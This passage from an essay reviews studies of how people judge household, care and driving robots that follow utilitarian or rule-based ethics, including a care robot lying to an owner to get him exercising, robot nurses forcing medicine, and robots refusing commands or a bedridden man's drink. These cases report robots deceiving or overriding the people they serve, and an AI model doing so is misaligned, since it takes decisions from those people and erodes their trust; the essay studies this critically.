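Some people would prefer that robots not make such decisions. Malle and Scheutz report that about 30% of participants in earlier mine experiments dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people generally considered robots less suitable than humans for making moral decisions, whatever the decision or its outcome. A study that asks only which of two choices a robot should make can miss this preference, because a participant who picks the utilitarian choice may still want a nurse to decide.

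People may also follow advice from a source they say they don't trust. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI advice changed people's decisions in nine sacrificial dilemmas about as much as human advice did. Mr Smith might likewise tell a researcher that he doesn't trust Jonas and then take its advice about his pills. A low trust rating is therefore weak evidence that owners would ignore a utilitarian robot, and their stated distrust would not protect them from bad advice.

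The cases about loyalty are closer to domestic life than those about killing. Most participants thought the engineer should stay with her mother, which suggests that people would side with Harriet if Robbie left for Somalia before cooking her dinner. But a robot isn't anyone's daughter, so the same participants might not mind if Robbie let the dinner burn to help a neighbour who had collapsed on the stairs.

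## Experiments on robots in household and care dilemmas

Few moral conflicts in a home are matters of life and death. Wächter and Lindner asked the same thirty students about the runaway mine train and three more ordinary problems, including Jonas's lie to Mr Smith. Their study is probably the most direct comparison so far of utilitarian and deontological household robots, and the utilitarian robot did much worse. But the result depends on what a utilitarian robot would do about a forbidden film and €10 of wrong change.

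### Four stories told by a robot

The students sat one at a time on a sofa facing a robotic head in an armchair. The robot, called Immanuel, told them about four of its robot colleagues. An experimenter sitting behind the student chose Immanuel's recorded lines, though the robot seemed to hold the conversation by itself.

The first two stories are about Jonas and the mine train. In the third, a robot called Maximilian is looking after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film rated for ages twelve and up. All the other children have seen it, but the child's parent has forbidden it. In the fourth, a robot called Simon does the shopping for an elderly woman, who has told it to put her change in a donation box for the local orphanage. The cashier gives Simon €10 too much. Simon can return the money or donate it, knowing that the cashier would have to cover the loss himself.

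After each story, Immanuel asked the student what its colleague should do and then revealed what the colleague had done. The student then rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame the colleague deserved. Each student heard only one ending per story, so roughly fifteen people rated each choice. The blame figures below are medians.

| Story | First choice | Blame | Students who wanted it | Second choice | Blame | Students who wanted it |
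|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Smith | Lie | 35 | 16 | Don't lie | 10 | 14 |
| Film | Allow it | 80 | 2 | Forbid it | 0 | 28 |
| Change | Donate the €10 | 70 | 3 | Give it back | 0 | 27 |
| Mine train | Save four | 30 | 24 | Save one | 50 | 6 |

Wächter and Lindner then decided that the utilitarian robot would make the first choice in every row and the deontological robot the second. For each robot, they added up the blame for its four choices and the number of students who had wanted them.

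| Robot | Total blame | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 215 | 45 |
| Deontological | 60 | 75 |
| Ranked values | 40 to 65 | 93 to 95 |

The third robot acts on whichever of two competing values ranks higher. Its values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. For example, conformity favours obeying the parent, and benevolence favours pleasing the child. The ranking leaves ties in the stories about Mr Smith and the mine, so the robot's totals depend on how it breaks them.

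Wächter and Lindner suggest that rules or ranked values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation. The case for ranked values is weaker than it looks from the totals, because they took the ranking from the students' blame ratings, and a robot built to match those ratings was bound to score well on them. No combination of choices could have received less than 40 units of blame or more than 95 units of agreement.

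### Counting more of the consequences

The students judged single choices, which Wächter and Lindner matched to theories afterwards, so no student judged a robot described as utilitarian. The utilitarian robot's total is 155 units higher than the deontological robot's, and the film and the change account for 150 of those units.

Wächter and Lindner have the utilitarian robot allow the film because this produces more happiness in that situation. They count the child's enjoyment that evening but not the parent's reaction the next morning. A parent who finds out may stop trusting Maximilian with the child, and the child may learn that the robot can be persuaded to overrule a parent. The film might also cause nightmares. A utilitarian who included these effects would probably have Maximilian forbid the film.

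The case of the wrong change is less clear-cut. Wächter and Lindner acknowledge that a utilitarian might be indifferent, since somebody gets the €10 either way. They prefer the donation because it benefits more people. But utilitarianism compares total well-being, which doesn't depend only on how many people benefit. If the orphanage has fifty children, each gets 20 cents' worth of benefit, while one cashier loses €10 from his wages. The donation could still do more good if the orphanage is desperate, and the cashier may never work out where the money went. However, shops would soon become wary of robots that kept wrong change, and the robots' owners would suffer for it.

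If the utilitarian robot forbids the film and returns the money, its totals become

Blame: 35 + 0 + 0 + 30 = 65

Agreement: 16 + 28 + 27 + 24 = 95

Its blame is now almost the same as the deontological robot's 60, and its agreement is higher than that robot's 75. If it forbids the film but still donates the money, its blame is 135 and its agreement is 71.

The deontological robot's score also depends on which rules it follows. Under the code that Wächter and Lindner assembled to attract little blame, the robot would lie to Mr Smith and save the four miners but still forbid the film and return the money, so it would also score 65 and 95. The totals therefore measure how students felt about eight choices, and they are of little use for judging a design until somebody has decided what a robot built that way would choose.

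The figure of 215 is still a fair warning about a robot that predicts consequences only up to the child's bedtime. Some of the consequentialist programs built so far predict only seconds ahead or count only the effects on the owner, and a robot running one of them might well show the film.

### Why the students objected

The students' reasons don't divide neatly between the two theories. Nobody defended the film by appealing to the child's happiness. Nine students said the robot should follow its instructions, and others mentioned the age rating or the wish to protect the child. In the shopping story, only one student called keeping the money stealing. The most common argument for returning it was that keeping it would harm the cashier, a consequence that a utilitarian would also count.

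Mr Smith's story divided participants most. Nine arguments for the lie were based on its usefulness, and six on its being a white lie. Seven arguments against it were that Mr Smith alone was responsible for his health, which is close to the objection to paternalism, and five were that the lie would betray his trust. Another five were that Jonas should find a different way to motivate him. The lie attracted more blame than honesty, 35 against 10, but the difference was not statistically significant after Wächter and Lindner corrected for multiple comparisons. With about fifteen people rating each choice, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

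Research on other robot lies also suggests that people don't reject them all. According to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), 498 people each read one story about a deceptive robot. They disapproved most of a robot housekeeper that secretly filmed a visitor. In another story, a shop robot falsely complained of pain while moving furniture, and a person asked someone else to take over. QUT's article on robot lies reports that people sometimes accept a lie that protects someone from harm. Jonas's threat is at least meant to protect Mr Smith, so some owners would probably forgive it, though they might not want to hear it themselves.

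### Forcing a patient to take medicine

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), asked people about a nurse whose patient refuses medicine. The story is set in 2035, and the nurse is either a human or an advanced robot. The supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes the medicine, because the patient might otherwise be in danger, but the nurse has information that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. In one ending, the nurse medicates the patient by force, and in the other, the nurse respects the refusal.

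The paper reports 2,150 participants across its four experiments, although the samples in its main analyses add up to 1,883. Participants rated the decision from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland, people rated forced medication about one point lower when a robot did it than when a human did. They rated robots and humans about equally for respecting the refusal. The later experiments tried to explain the difference away and couldn't:

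- **Competence.** The researchers told 981 online participants that the nurse was either precise and admired or constantly making mistakes. People still rated the robot about 0.6 points lower for using force, whether it was competent or not.
- **Luck.** In a story read by 267 library visitors in Helsinki, the patient either stayed the same or died the next day of a sudden illness. A death made people approve less of whatever the nurse had done, but the robot still did worse when it used force.
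- **The doctor.** For 500 online participants, the doctor giving the order was either a human or an AI. The robot lost approval for using force in both cases. People most approved of a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor.

In the competence experiment, people preferred that an incompetent human nurse follow the doctor's order and that a competent one respect the patient. Their preference did not reverse in this way for robots. They gave even an error-prone robot no credit for obeying the doctor, so a manufacturer can't expect people to excuse force because the robot was only following instructions.

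These results count strongly against a robot that forces medicine on people, but less clearly against a utilitarian one. Because the patient could recover without the drug, the fear and distress of being held down could easily outweigh the small medical benefit, so a utilitarian robot might also hold back. To separate the two designs, the researchers would have needed a case in which the patient would probably die without the drug. They mention an earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems (2020), in which people's judgments of care robots varied with the seriousness of the illness and with whether the robot repeated its request or used force. That gives some reason to expect more tolerance when more is at stake.

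The robot in the story also both respects the patient and disobeys the doctor, so people might have liked its independence more than its respect. But the students in Immanuel's laboratory overwhelmingly wanted Maximilian to do what the parent said, so people don't seem to favour disobedience in general. Both results may be explained by the fact that a parent has the right to decide what a ten-year-old watches, whereas a doctor doesn't usually have the right to force treatment on an adult.

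### What care-home residents said

Laakasuo and colleagues also sent an anthropologist to nine care homes in southern Finland to read the forced version of the story to 30 residents aged 69 to 97. Most were old enough to easily imagine themselves as the patient. They usually reacted with fear and dislike, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to him. Many were so concerned about this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. A few residents who needed the most care were less upset and supposed that they would get used to anything.

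The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others said a human could at least explain the doctor's reasons or go back and ask him. They saw the robot as cold and impossible to negotiate with. This complaint also applies to Jonas if it simply announces a decision, but it would be less serious for a robot that could explain its decision and change it.

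An 83-year-old woman gave a reason that fits either Kantian or utilitarian ethics: "I don't think it should've forced the medication. Because it wasn't necessary." A Kantian might say the decision belonged to the patient even if the medicine had been necessary, but her answer doesn't show whether she would agree.

### A nurse who insists without using force

An online experiment in Portuguese used a milder conflict. Its 524 participants, most of them Brazilian, read about Lena, a human or robot nurse caring for a woman at home. The patient has a physical illness but no mental impairment, and refuses her medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the refusal or tells the patient she will have to take the medicine, and the story ends there.

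Participants rated Lena from 1 to 7. These averages combine the human and robot versions.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena doesn't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People again preferred the nurse who respected the patient's choice, and they found that nurse much warmer. But they thought the insistent nurse slightly more competent and trustworthy. They trusted the insistent nurse more only when Lena described the benefits of the medicine (5.54, versus 5.01 for the respectful nurse). When Lena described the harm of refusing, people trusted both about equally.

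This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Part of a nurse's job is to get patients to take their medicine, so a nurse who gives up at the first refusal may seem kind but not very good at the job. The warmth difference is about five times as large as the competence difference. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) reports a similar split for a robot that playfully deceived people while handing them something. They enjoyed this more than a straightforward handover and thought the robot a little more competent, but they rated it lower for ethics, transparency and benevolence. Jonas might likewise impress Mr Smith's daughter with a clever lie that got Mr Smith exercising, but also make her wonder what else it would lie about.

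Unlike the Finnish participants, the Portuguese speakers judged the human and robot nurses about equally acceptable, even when Lena overruled the patient. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Lena told the patient she would have to take the medicine, but did not hold her down. People may especially dislike a robot using force, since nobody can appeal to its sympathy once it has started. Lena also gave a reason, which some of the Finnish residents thought a robot couldn't do. The Finnish story said that the medicine wasn't strictly necessary, while Lena's patient heard only that it would help her. The human Lena, like the robot, followed instructions from an AI system, which may have made the two seem more alike.

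The samples differed as well. The Portuguese-language researchers recruited through social networks and acquaintances, and 70% of the participants who gave their sex were women. Nobody has tested both stories on the same people, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The safest lesson for a manufacturer is that arguing with a patient may damage a robot's reputation much less than grabbing his arm.

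### Ending a patient's life

Robots again lost approval when deciding whether to let someone die. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. In the basic story, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor decides whether to turn off his life support.

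People generally approved more of turning off the patient's life support than of keeping it on. But they approved less of turning it off when a robot made the decision than when a human doctor did, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale among 628 English speakers and about 0.5 points among 301 Czech speakers. Neither group rated robot and human doctors differently for keeping the patient alive.

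With Andy, the robot lost approval for the choice people liked more, whereas in the nursing experiments it lost approval for the less popular one. A robot therefore can't always avoid losing approval by doing what most people would do. The difference may be because turning off life support can't be undone. If people doubt a robot's judgment, they may want it to be cautious, and keeping Andy alive leaves time for someone to correct a mistake.

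Three further experiments put two doctors in the story, one recommending a decision and one making it. Approval for turning off the machine was highest when both were human and tended to fall as AI took over more of the process. Having a human in one of the two roles did not completely restore approval.

Another experiment, with 830 participants, gave the choice to the patient. An elderly person with a terminal illness feels as if he is suffocating and repeatedly asks for help to die. Depending on the version, the doctor withholds treatment, removes a respirator, gives a risky painkiller that turns out to be fatal, or causes death by deep sedation. People approved less of a robot doctor than a human one in every case except removing the respirator, where the difference was not statistically significant.

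A patient's request may narrow the gap between how people judge a robot and a human who carry it out, but it doesn't seem to close it. The difference for removing the respirator was still 0.3 points in the human's favour, and the statistical tests didn't clearly show that it was smaller than the others. According to the paper's summary, the gap disappeared when doctors gave a lethal injection, but the results show a clear gap for medically assisted death.

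Information about the robot's abilities changed the judgments too. When the story described the human and robot doctors as highly competent, people approved of them about equally for turning off life support, but now preferred the human when the decision was to keep it on. In the last experiment, all 1,097 participants read about a robot doctor. They approved slightly more of a robot that could explain its method, and also of one with a better record. The researchers estimated that about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy would make up for the lack of an explanation.

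None of these experiments compares a Kantian robot with a utilitarian one. They mainly compare a robot with a human making the same choice, and the story about Andy leaves out what he would have wanted, which a Kantian would need to know. The experiments are relevant to acceptance because they show that a robot can make the decision people prefer and still lose approval for being a machine.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) suggests one way around this. In its fifth study, 302 people were asked about an AI that either checked that moral rules were followed or made moral decisions. Preference for the AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. In the decision group, 52% said moral situations need humans because such situations are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% in the checking group. People might therefore prefer a robot that applies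 agreed rules and passes hard cases to a person. But the participants were considering AI in general, and a robot that reports its owner for breaking a rule might be much less welcome than one that checks its own behaviour.

### Robots that refuse dangerous requests

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people about robots that refuse, whereas in the experiments so far the patient refused. They were building a simulator for training robots to turn down unsafe commands and needed to know how people would react. Their 54 participants mostly lived in Ukraine and had an average age of 22. Each read ten stories in which somebody gives a robot a clearly risky instruction.

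In one story, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate loaded above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it anyway, refuses because someone could get hurt, or refuses but offers to fetch a dolly and move the crate with that. Each participant saw one response per story and rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

| Robot's response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern | 6.11 |
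| Refuses and offers a safer way | 6.20 |

Those are large differences, even for a small study. People also thought the robot that offered an alternative was the safest, and the one that expressed concern was the most empathetic. Obeying every order seems to be a poor way for a robot to win trust, at least when the order is obviously dangerous.

Because nobody rated a plain "no", the study can't show how much of the trust came from the refusal itself and how much from the way the robot refused. It also didn't include harmless requests that a robot refused by mistake, so a robot that always refused might have earned excellent ratings in these ten stories despite being useless in practice.

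A utilitarian robot and a Kantian one would usually agree about the crate. The utilitarian robot would refuse because an accident would do more harm than a delay, and the Kantian robot would refuse because endangering a colleague fails to respect him. They would be more likely to disagree if the order put only the person giving it at risk. Kuzmenko and Shvai set their stories in hospitals, laboratories, warehouses, offices and public spaces, and don't separate risks to the speaker from risks to other people.

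That distinction matters in a home. If Harriet tells Robbie to carry boiling oil past a toddler, hardly anyone will mind when Robbie refuses. If she asks for a third glass of wine, a refusal in the same concerned tone could sound like a lecture. It would also be milder than forced medication, because she could pour the wine herself. A man who can't leave his bed can't do that, so a robot's refusal may amount to control over what he drinks. High trust ratings for a robot that refuses to overload a crate are not a good reason for a manufacturer to build one that refuses him a drink.

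### What holds across the studies

In the nursing and film stories, people tended to favour the robot that left a decision to whoever had the right to make it. They wanted the parent to decide about the film and the patient about the medicine. This preference fits the humanity formula well, but it also fits a utilitarian design that gives heavy weight to autonomy and to the trust people lose when a robot overrules them. It counts against a cruder utilitarian design that considers only short-term effects, such as pleasure that evening or blood pressure the next day.

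An experiment that distinguished these designs would need a competent adult whose refusal would clearly harm him more than being overruled would distress him. For example, Mr Smith could refuse insulin when the result of refusing was certain, and the robot could use a harmless trick he would never discover. A utilitarian robot would then have a strong reason to trick him, while a Kantian one would still have to be honest. Jonas's original lie is the closest case among these studies, and the students split 16 to 14 over it. People who reject forced medication may therefore still accept a smaller interference, particularly if it works.

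Explanations seem to help as well, though the evidence is indirect. The care-home residents wanted somebody they could question, and people slightly preferred robot doctors whose methods could be explained. Both trusted refusals in Kuzmenko and Shvai's stories came with a reason or an alternative. A simple rule may have an advantage because "I won't do that without your permission" is easier to understand than a sum over possible outcomes. But a utilitarian robot can also give its owner a short reason, such as that the floor is wet, and most people would probably not ask for the full calculation.

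None of these studies observed people living with such a robot. Apart from the students who talked to Immanuel, most participants read a story in a library or online. Even the Finnish residents, who knew what it was like to depend on carers, had to imagine the robot. Researchers still often work this way. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), participants watched videos of four types of care robot, including one that lifts patients into bed, and then filled in questionnaires.

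Living with a robot could make people judge it more or less favourably. Mr Smith might be outraged by a robot's lie in a story, but grateful for a similar lie if, six months later, it has helped him climb the stairs. He might also admire a robot for politely refusing one dangerous request, but be tired of it by the tenth refusal, when he has only asked for salt on his potatoes.

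## Surveys, polls and market studies of what people would live with

People who admire a robot's refusal in a story may want a more obliging robot at home. Researchers have used several surveys to test whether the machine people think is right differs from the one they would choose for themselves. The best-known evidence is about driverless cars, but one poll was about a care robot and a patient who wants a drink.

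### Whisky for Emma, junk food for Jack

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a group that studies robot design and policy, described two patients who want something their doctors have advised against. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to fetch things for herself. She tells her care robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. He tells his robot to bring him junk food. Respondents rated how often the robot should obey, from never to always, if the patient owned it and if somebody else did.

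Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it. Fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey if the patient owned it said it should never obey if someone else did.

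Neither moral theory easily explains this. The drink does Emma the same harm whoever paid for the robot, so a utilitarian robot that considered only her health would treat the two cases alike. Under the humanity formula, her right to decide what she drinks depends on whether she can decide for herself. Her addiction may put that in doubt, but who paid for the robot doesn't affect it. A Kantian could say that a hospital may lend her a robot on condition that it never fetches alcohol, just as a friend may decline to buy her a bottle. But Emma can't go to the cupboard herself, so the hospital's condition would in practice stop her drinking.

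Many respondents seem to have been thinking about property. One wrote that "People should be able to do whatever they want with their property." But when the pollsters asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. Others put the patient's health first, and some looked for a compromise. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. This would leave the decision with Emma, but she would soon learn to repeat her request until the robot obeyed.

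The respondents had chosen to answer a poll about robot ethics, so they may not be typical of the public. They also considered both kinds of ownership, which may have encouraged different answers. Still, the shift is large, and it matters to manufacturers because the buyer of a care robot may be a hospital, an insurer or the user's daughter. Although Emma would have to live with either robot, the public might accept a stricter one from a hospital than from a shop.

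### Letting a child win

In January 2020, Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 lay people about the same cases they had given to ethicists. In one, an older adult learning to sort pills is getting frustrated, and a deception might keep her at the task. In another, a child is losing at Connect Four, and a robot or an adult could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat. The lay people gave their own opinions, while the 22 ethicists who replied, out of 30 invited, said what each moral theory would allow.

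When the adult got half the pills wrong and the child lost five games in a row, lay people were significantly less willing to allow deception of the adult than of the child. The ethicists' answers showed the same pattern whether they applied Kantian ethics or utilitarianism. When the adult and the child each made only one mistake, the difference was not statistically significant for lay people or for either theory.

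Public opinion therefore matched both theories in the more serious case, but this only concerns the difference between the two tasks, not how many people would accept either deception. Some of the ethicists must have thought that a Kantian may let a child win, because if they had all thought Kant forbids every deception, their Kantian answers would have been the same for the adult and the child. The researchers also left out "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the ethicists' responses about pills and 38% of those about the game.

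The survey is a poor guide to what people would think of Jonas's lie. A badly sorted pill can kill, so a robot that falsely encourages someone who keeps making mistakes sorting pills may harm that person, and a utilitarian has as much reason as a Kantian to object. Jonas's lie is supposed to make Mr Smith healthier, so the two theories disagree about it.

### Cars that people want others to buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In the basic scenario, a driverless car must either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice the passenger. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

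The researchers then asked people to imagine riding in the car with someone else, such as a relative. Participants still tended to think the sacrifice was moral, but they didn't want to buy a car that would make it. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Other participants divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

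Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because participants seemed to agree that everyone would be better off if all driverless cars minimised deaths, but each had a reason to ride in one that put its passengers first. A law requiring cars to minimise deaths could remove that temptation, but participants disliked the law too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it.

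Refusing a utilitarian driverless car could be more dangerous than accepting one. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary car has 100 chances in a million of killing its owner each year and a driverless car has 10. If the rule about sacrificing passengers adds one more chance, the owner of the utilitarian car faces 11, while someone who keeps an ordinary car to avoid the rule faces 100. People may refuse anyway, since it is easier to picture a car sacrificing its owner than all the crashes it would prevent.

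### Whether later studies found the same gap

The finding that people consider utilitarian cars more moral has held up fairly well. Joo and Kim found in 2023 that people rated these cars as more ethical and better for society, according to *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025). But some of the support may come from the way researchers ask the question. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman discuss the criticism that such studies force people to choose between two victims, when many would rather treat everyone equally. In one large follow-up study, about 40% of participants chose equal treatment when they had the option.

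The gap between approving and buying varies much more. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 55.3% wanted all driverless cars to save the most lives, and 45.7% would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, the most popular car always saved pedestrians; 54.6% wanted this rule for everyone, and 56.9% would choose such a car for themselves. Both gaps are much smaller than the American results would suggest.

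But when participants imagined that a young relative would often ride in the car, the share choosing one that protected its occupants rose from 23.4% to 57% in Britain and from 15.6% to 40.2% in Japan. When they imagined that this relative would often be a pedestrian, half of the British participants and nearly three quarters of the Japanese chose the car that saved pedestrians.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles: How Perspective-Taking Accessibility Alters Moral Judgments*, argue that the original gap arose because participants imagined themselves only as passengers. In the first of three experiments with 300 people each, participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve to save ten pedestrians and one that would protect its passenger. People who imagined themselves as the passenger gave about £10,000 more to the protective car. People who read that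 they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians gave about £30,000 more to the utilitarian car. The second experiment had similar results.

This reversal may not predict what people would buy. When Harriet crosses the road, her safety depends on other people's cars, and her own is probably parked. Thinking as a pedestrian gives her a good reason to vote for a law requiring utilitarian cars but a much weaker one to buy such a car herself. Participants also had to spend the whole budget, so they couldn't refuse both cars.

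*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) compared four kinds of car programming among 460 people in China. The utilitarian car saves the most people, and the self-protective car saves its owner. The Rawlsian car minimises the highest risk of death that anyone faces. The hybrid car saves its owner when the choice is between the owner and pedestrians, but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are in danger.

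| Car | Would design it | Would buy it | Moral acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 83.9% | 77.4% | 5.00 |
| Rawlsian | 58.3% | 55.7% | 4.28 |
| Utilitarian | 55.7% | 44.1% | 3.97 |
| Self-protective | 39.1% | 41.5% | 3.50 |

The utilitarian car again lost support when people thought about buying it. But the self-protective car did no better, so participants weren't acting only out of self-interest. The hybrid's popularity is odd, because it would kill five pedestrians to save its owner, just as the self-protective car would. People may have liked that it would take pedestrians' safety into account in other crashes. It was also the last car in the survey, so participants had already considered the drawbacks of the other three.

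In a choice experiment in South Korea, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026, *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*) asked 1,032 people to choose among cars that differed in price, yearly accident risk, legal responsibility, how far the owner could personalise the program, and whether the car protected drivers or pedestrians. On average, whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. They cared much more about a low accident risk and about making manufacturers or software developers responsible instead of drivers. The average could hide opposite preferences, and men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes did lean towards cars that protect the driver. Even so, people seem to care less about the crash rule when they see it alongside the price and the safety record, as they would when buying a car.

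The owner of a utilitarian car may still not let it act as designed. *Willingness to take responsibility* (2024) reports that 88.2% of participants chose to take over the driving when the car was about to sacrifice the driver to save pedestrians. Even among those whose own intention matched what the car was about to do, 77.4% took over. Some of these people may have wanted to make the sacrifice themselves, but others probably changed their minds.

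By contrast, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put people in several driving dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier research in which most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's point of view. However, these results concern what people would do or approve of in a crash, and someone willing to die for ten strangers might still not want to pay for a car that makes that decision for him.

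### From the car to the kitchen

A household robot creates the same kind of social dilemma when helping an outsider inconveniences its owner. Harriet would want her neighbour's robot to leave the ironing and help her if she collapsed on the stairs, but she might prefer her own robot to finish cooking dinner before helping the neighbour in the same situation. A rule requiring every robot to stop for an emergency would be better for both of them. It would also be easier to accept than the law about cars, because Harriet would risk a burnt dinner rather than her life.

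The comparison fails for paternalism, where nobody is taking advantage of other people's sacrifices. Mr Smith might still approve of robots that trick other old men into exercising but not want one himself. He would object because he dislikes being tricked, and a law that applied to everyone wouldn't change that. The driverless car studies can't show how common this attitude is. The poll about Emma and Jack can't either, because respondents said what a robot should do for someone else. Researchers could easily ask the same people what they would want in Emma's place.

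Experience also matters more with a home robot than with a self-driving car. Most drivers would never face the crash in the story, so they can only imagine it when they judge the car's ethics. Mr Smith gets his reminders every day and can find out within a week how Jonas responds to a refusal.

The car studies also provide little evidence in favour of a Kantian robot. Most of them compare a car that minimises deaths with one that puts its owner first, and always putting the owner first is not a Kantian duty. Someone who refuses to buy the utilitarian car may object to its impartiality without wanting a machine that follows strict rules.

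Takaguchi and colleagues recommend letting owners choose the crash setting of a driverless car, an idea that programmers have also tried in service robots. In their British sample, 74% said they were likely to buy a driverless car with no crash setting specified, but only 47% said so if every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of settings would lead the most people to buy. That is plausible, but participants gave the higher figures before reading about the possible settings, so those figures don't show whether people would buy a car because it offered a choice.

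At home, such a choice would suit Mr Smith's reminders better than it would suit emergencies, in which the neighbours have a stake too.

### Moral robots and efficient robots in shops

*Customer Responses to (Im)Moral Behavior of Service Robots* (Kegel and Stock-Homburg, 2023) reports four online experiments about a shop robot that behaved morally or immorally towards customers. The experiments used both a humanoid robot and an android, a robot made to look like a real person. The robot's behaviour significantly affected people's trust in it and their ethical concerns about it.

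*Moral Machines* (Kegel, 2025), a dissertation from Darmstadt, used field experiments and interviews with customers in retail and personal services to examine whether people prefer a moral robot or an efficient one when they can't have both. Kegel relates this preference to product involvement, or how much a purchase matters to the customer. The same person could therefore prefer a moral robot for one purchase and an efficient one for another.

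Choosing between morality and efficiency is different from choosing between Kant and utilitarianism, because for a utilitarian, efficiency is part of what makes a robot's behaviour right or wrong. Suppose a shop robot spends ten minutes explaining the faults of a cheap hearing aid while six people wait. A Kantian would approve of its honesty, but a utilitarian would also count the sixty minutes that the others lose between them. A customer at the back of the queue who prefers the faster robot may just want to get home, but a utilitarian robot would still have to consider his impatience.

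### Worries that don't keep people away

People may also use a robot they have moral doubts about. Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction…*, showed 341 people a one-minute video of the humanoid robot Pepper chatting with people at a Swiss business school. Participants then rated several ethical concerns and said whether they would use a robot like this in places like hotels, restaurants or hospitals.

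Respondents' greatest concern was that robots would replace workers, which they rated 5.25 out of 7 on average, but this did not significantly affect whether they intended to use one. Trust and safety had the strongest link with intention to use, followed by the robot's human-like social behaviour. People who worried about privacy were less willing to use the robot, but that link was weaker.

The robot's autonomy also didn't predict people's intention to use it. In this survey, autonomy meant the robot's ability to act without human control, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether a robot respects their decisions. It is also consistent with people's disapproval of robot nurses that force medicine on patients.

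Together, the survey and the shop experiments suggest how a robot's ethics could affect its sales. If bad behaviour lowers trust, and people avoid robots they don't trust, then a robot caught lying might lose customers. But the Swiss survey mainly measured whether people thought robots were safe and whether they feared harmful errors, and an owner could think Jonas is safe without believing what it says about junkyards.

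Customers also seem unlikely to divide neatly into utilitarians and deontologists. Metzler and Lewis (2008), in *Ethical Views, Religious Views, and Acceptance of Robotic Applications*, asked people, mostly from Oklahoma City University, how much they agreed with simple statements of several moral theories and whether they approved of nine uses of lifelike robots. A computer sorted the 71 complete answers into two groups. The group that agreed more with the utilitarian statement also agreed more with the deontological one, and the groups' average approval of the robots was almost the same. The survey is small and old, but it gives manufacturers no reason to design a separate model for each theory.

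### What people say and what they pay for

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in surveys, from revealed preferences, which people show when they make choices and have to live with the result. Almost all the evidence about driverless cars concerns stated preferences. Takaguchi and colleagues tried to make it more realistic by asking participants to choose between cars at different prices. They estimated from the British answers that a car that saved the most lives was worth about £3,170 more to people than one that protected its occupants, and £10,700 more than one that always saved pedestrians. In Japan, the car that saved pedestrians was worth £4,180 more than the one that saved the most lives.

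According to the estimates, 25 British participants would have paid up to £40,000 extra to avoid the car that saved pedestrians, although the most expensive car in the experiment cost £23,000. Since nobody had to pay, these figures are better evidence of which car people preferred than of how much they would spend. Virtual reality can make a crash feel more lifelike than a written story, as *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* points out, but participants still know that nobody will die.

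Sales are harder to fake, but they can be as difficult to interpret as the advance orders for NEO. A sale shows a moral preference only if the buyer knows how the robot decides and could have bought a similar one that decides differently. If Mr Smith's daughter buys Jonas, the sale shows what she wants for her father.

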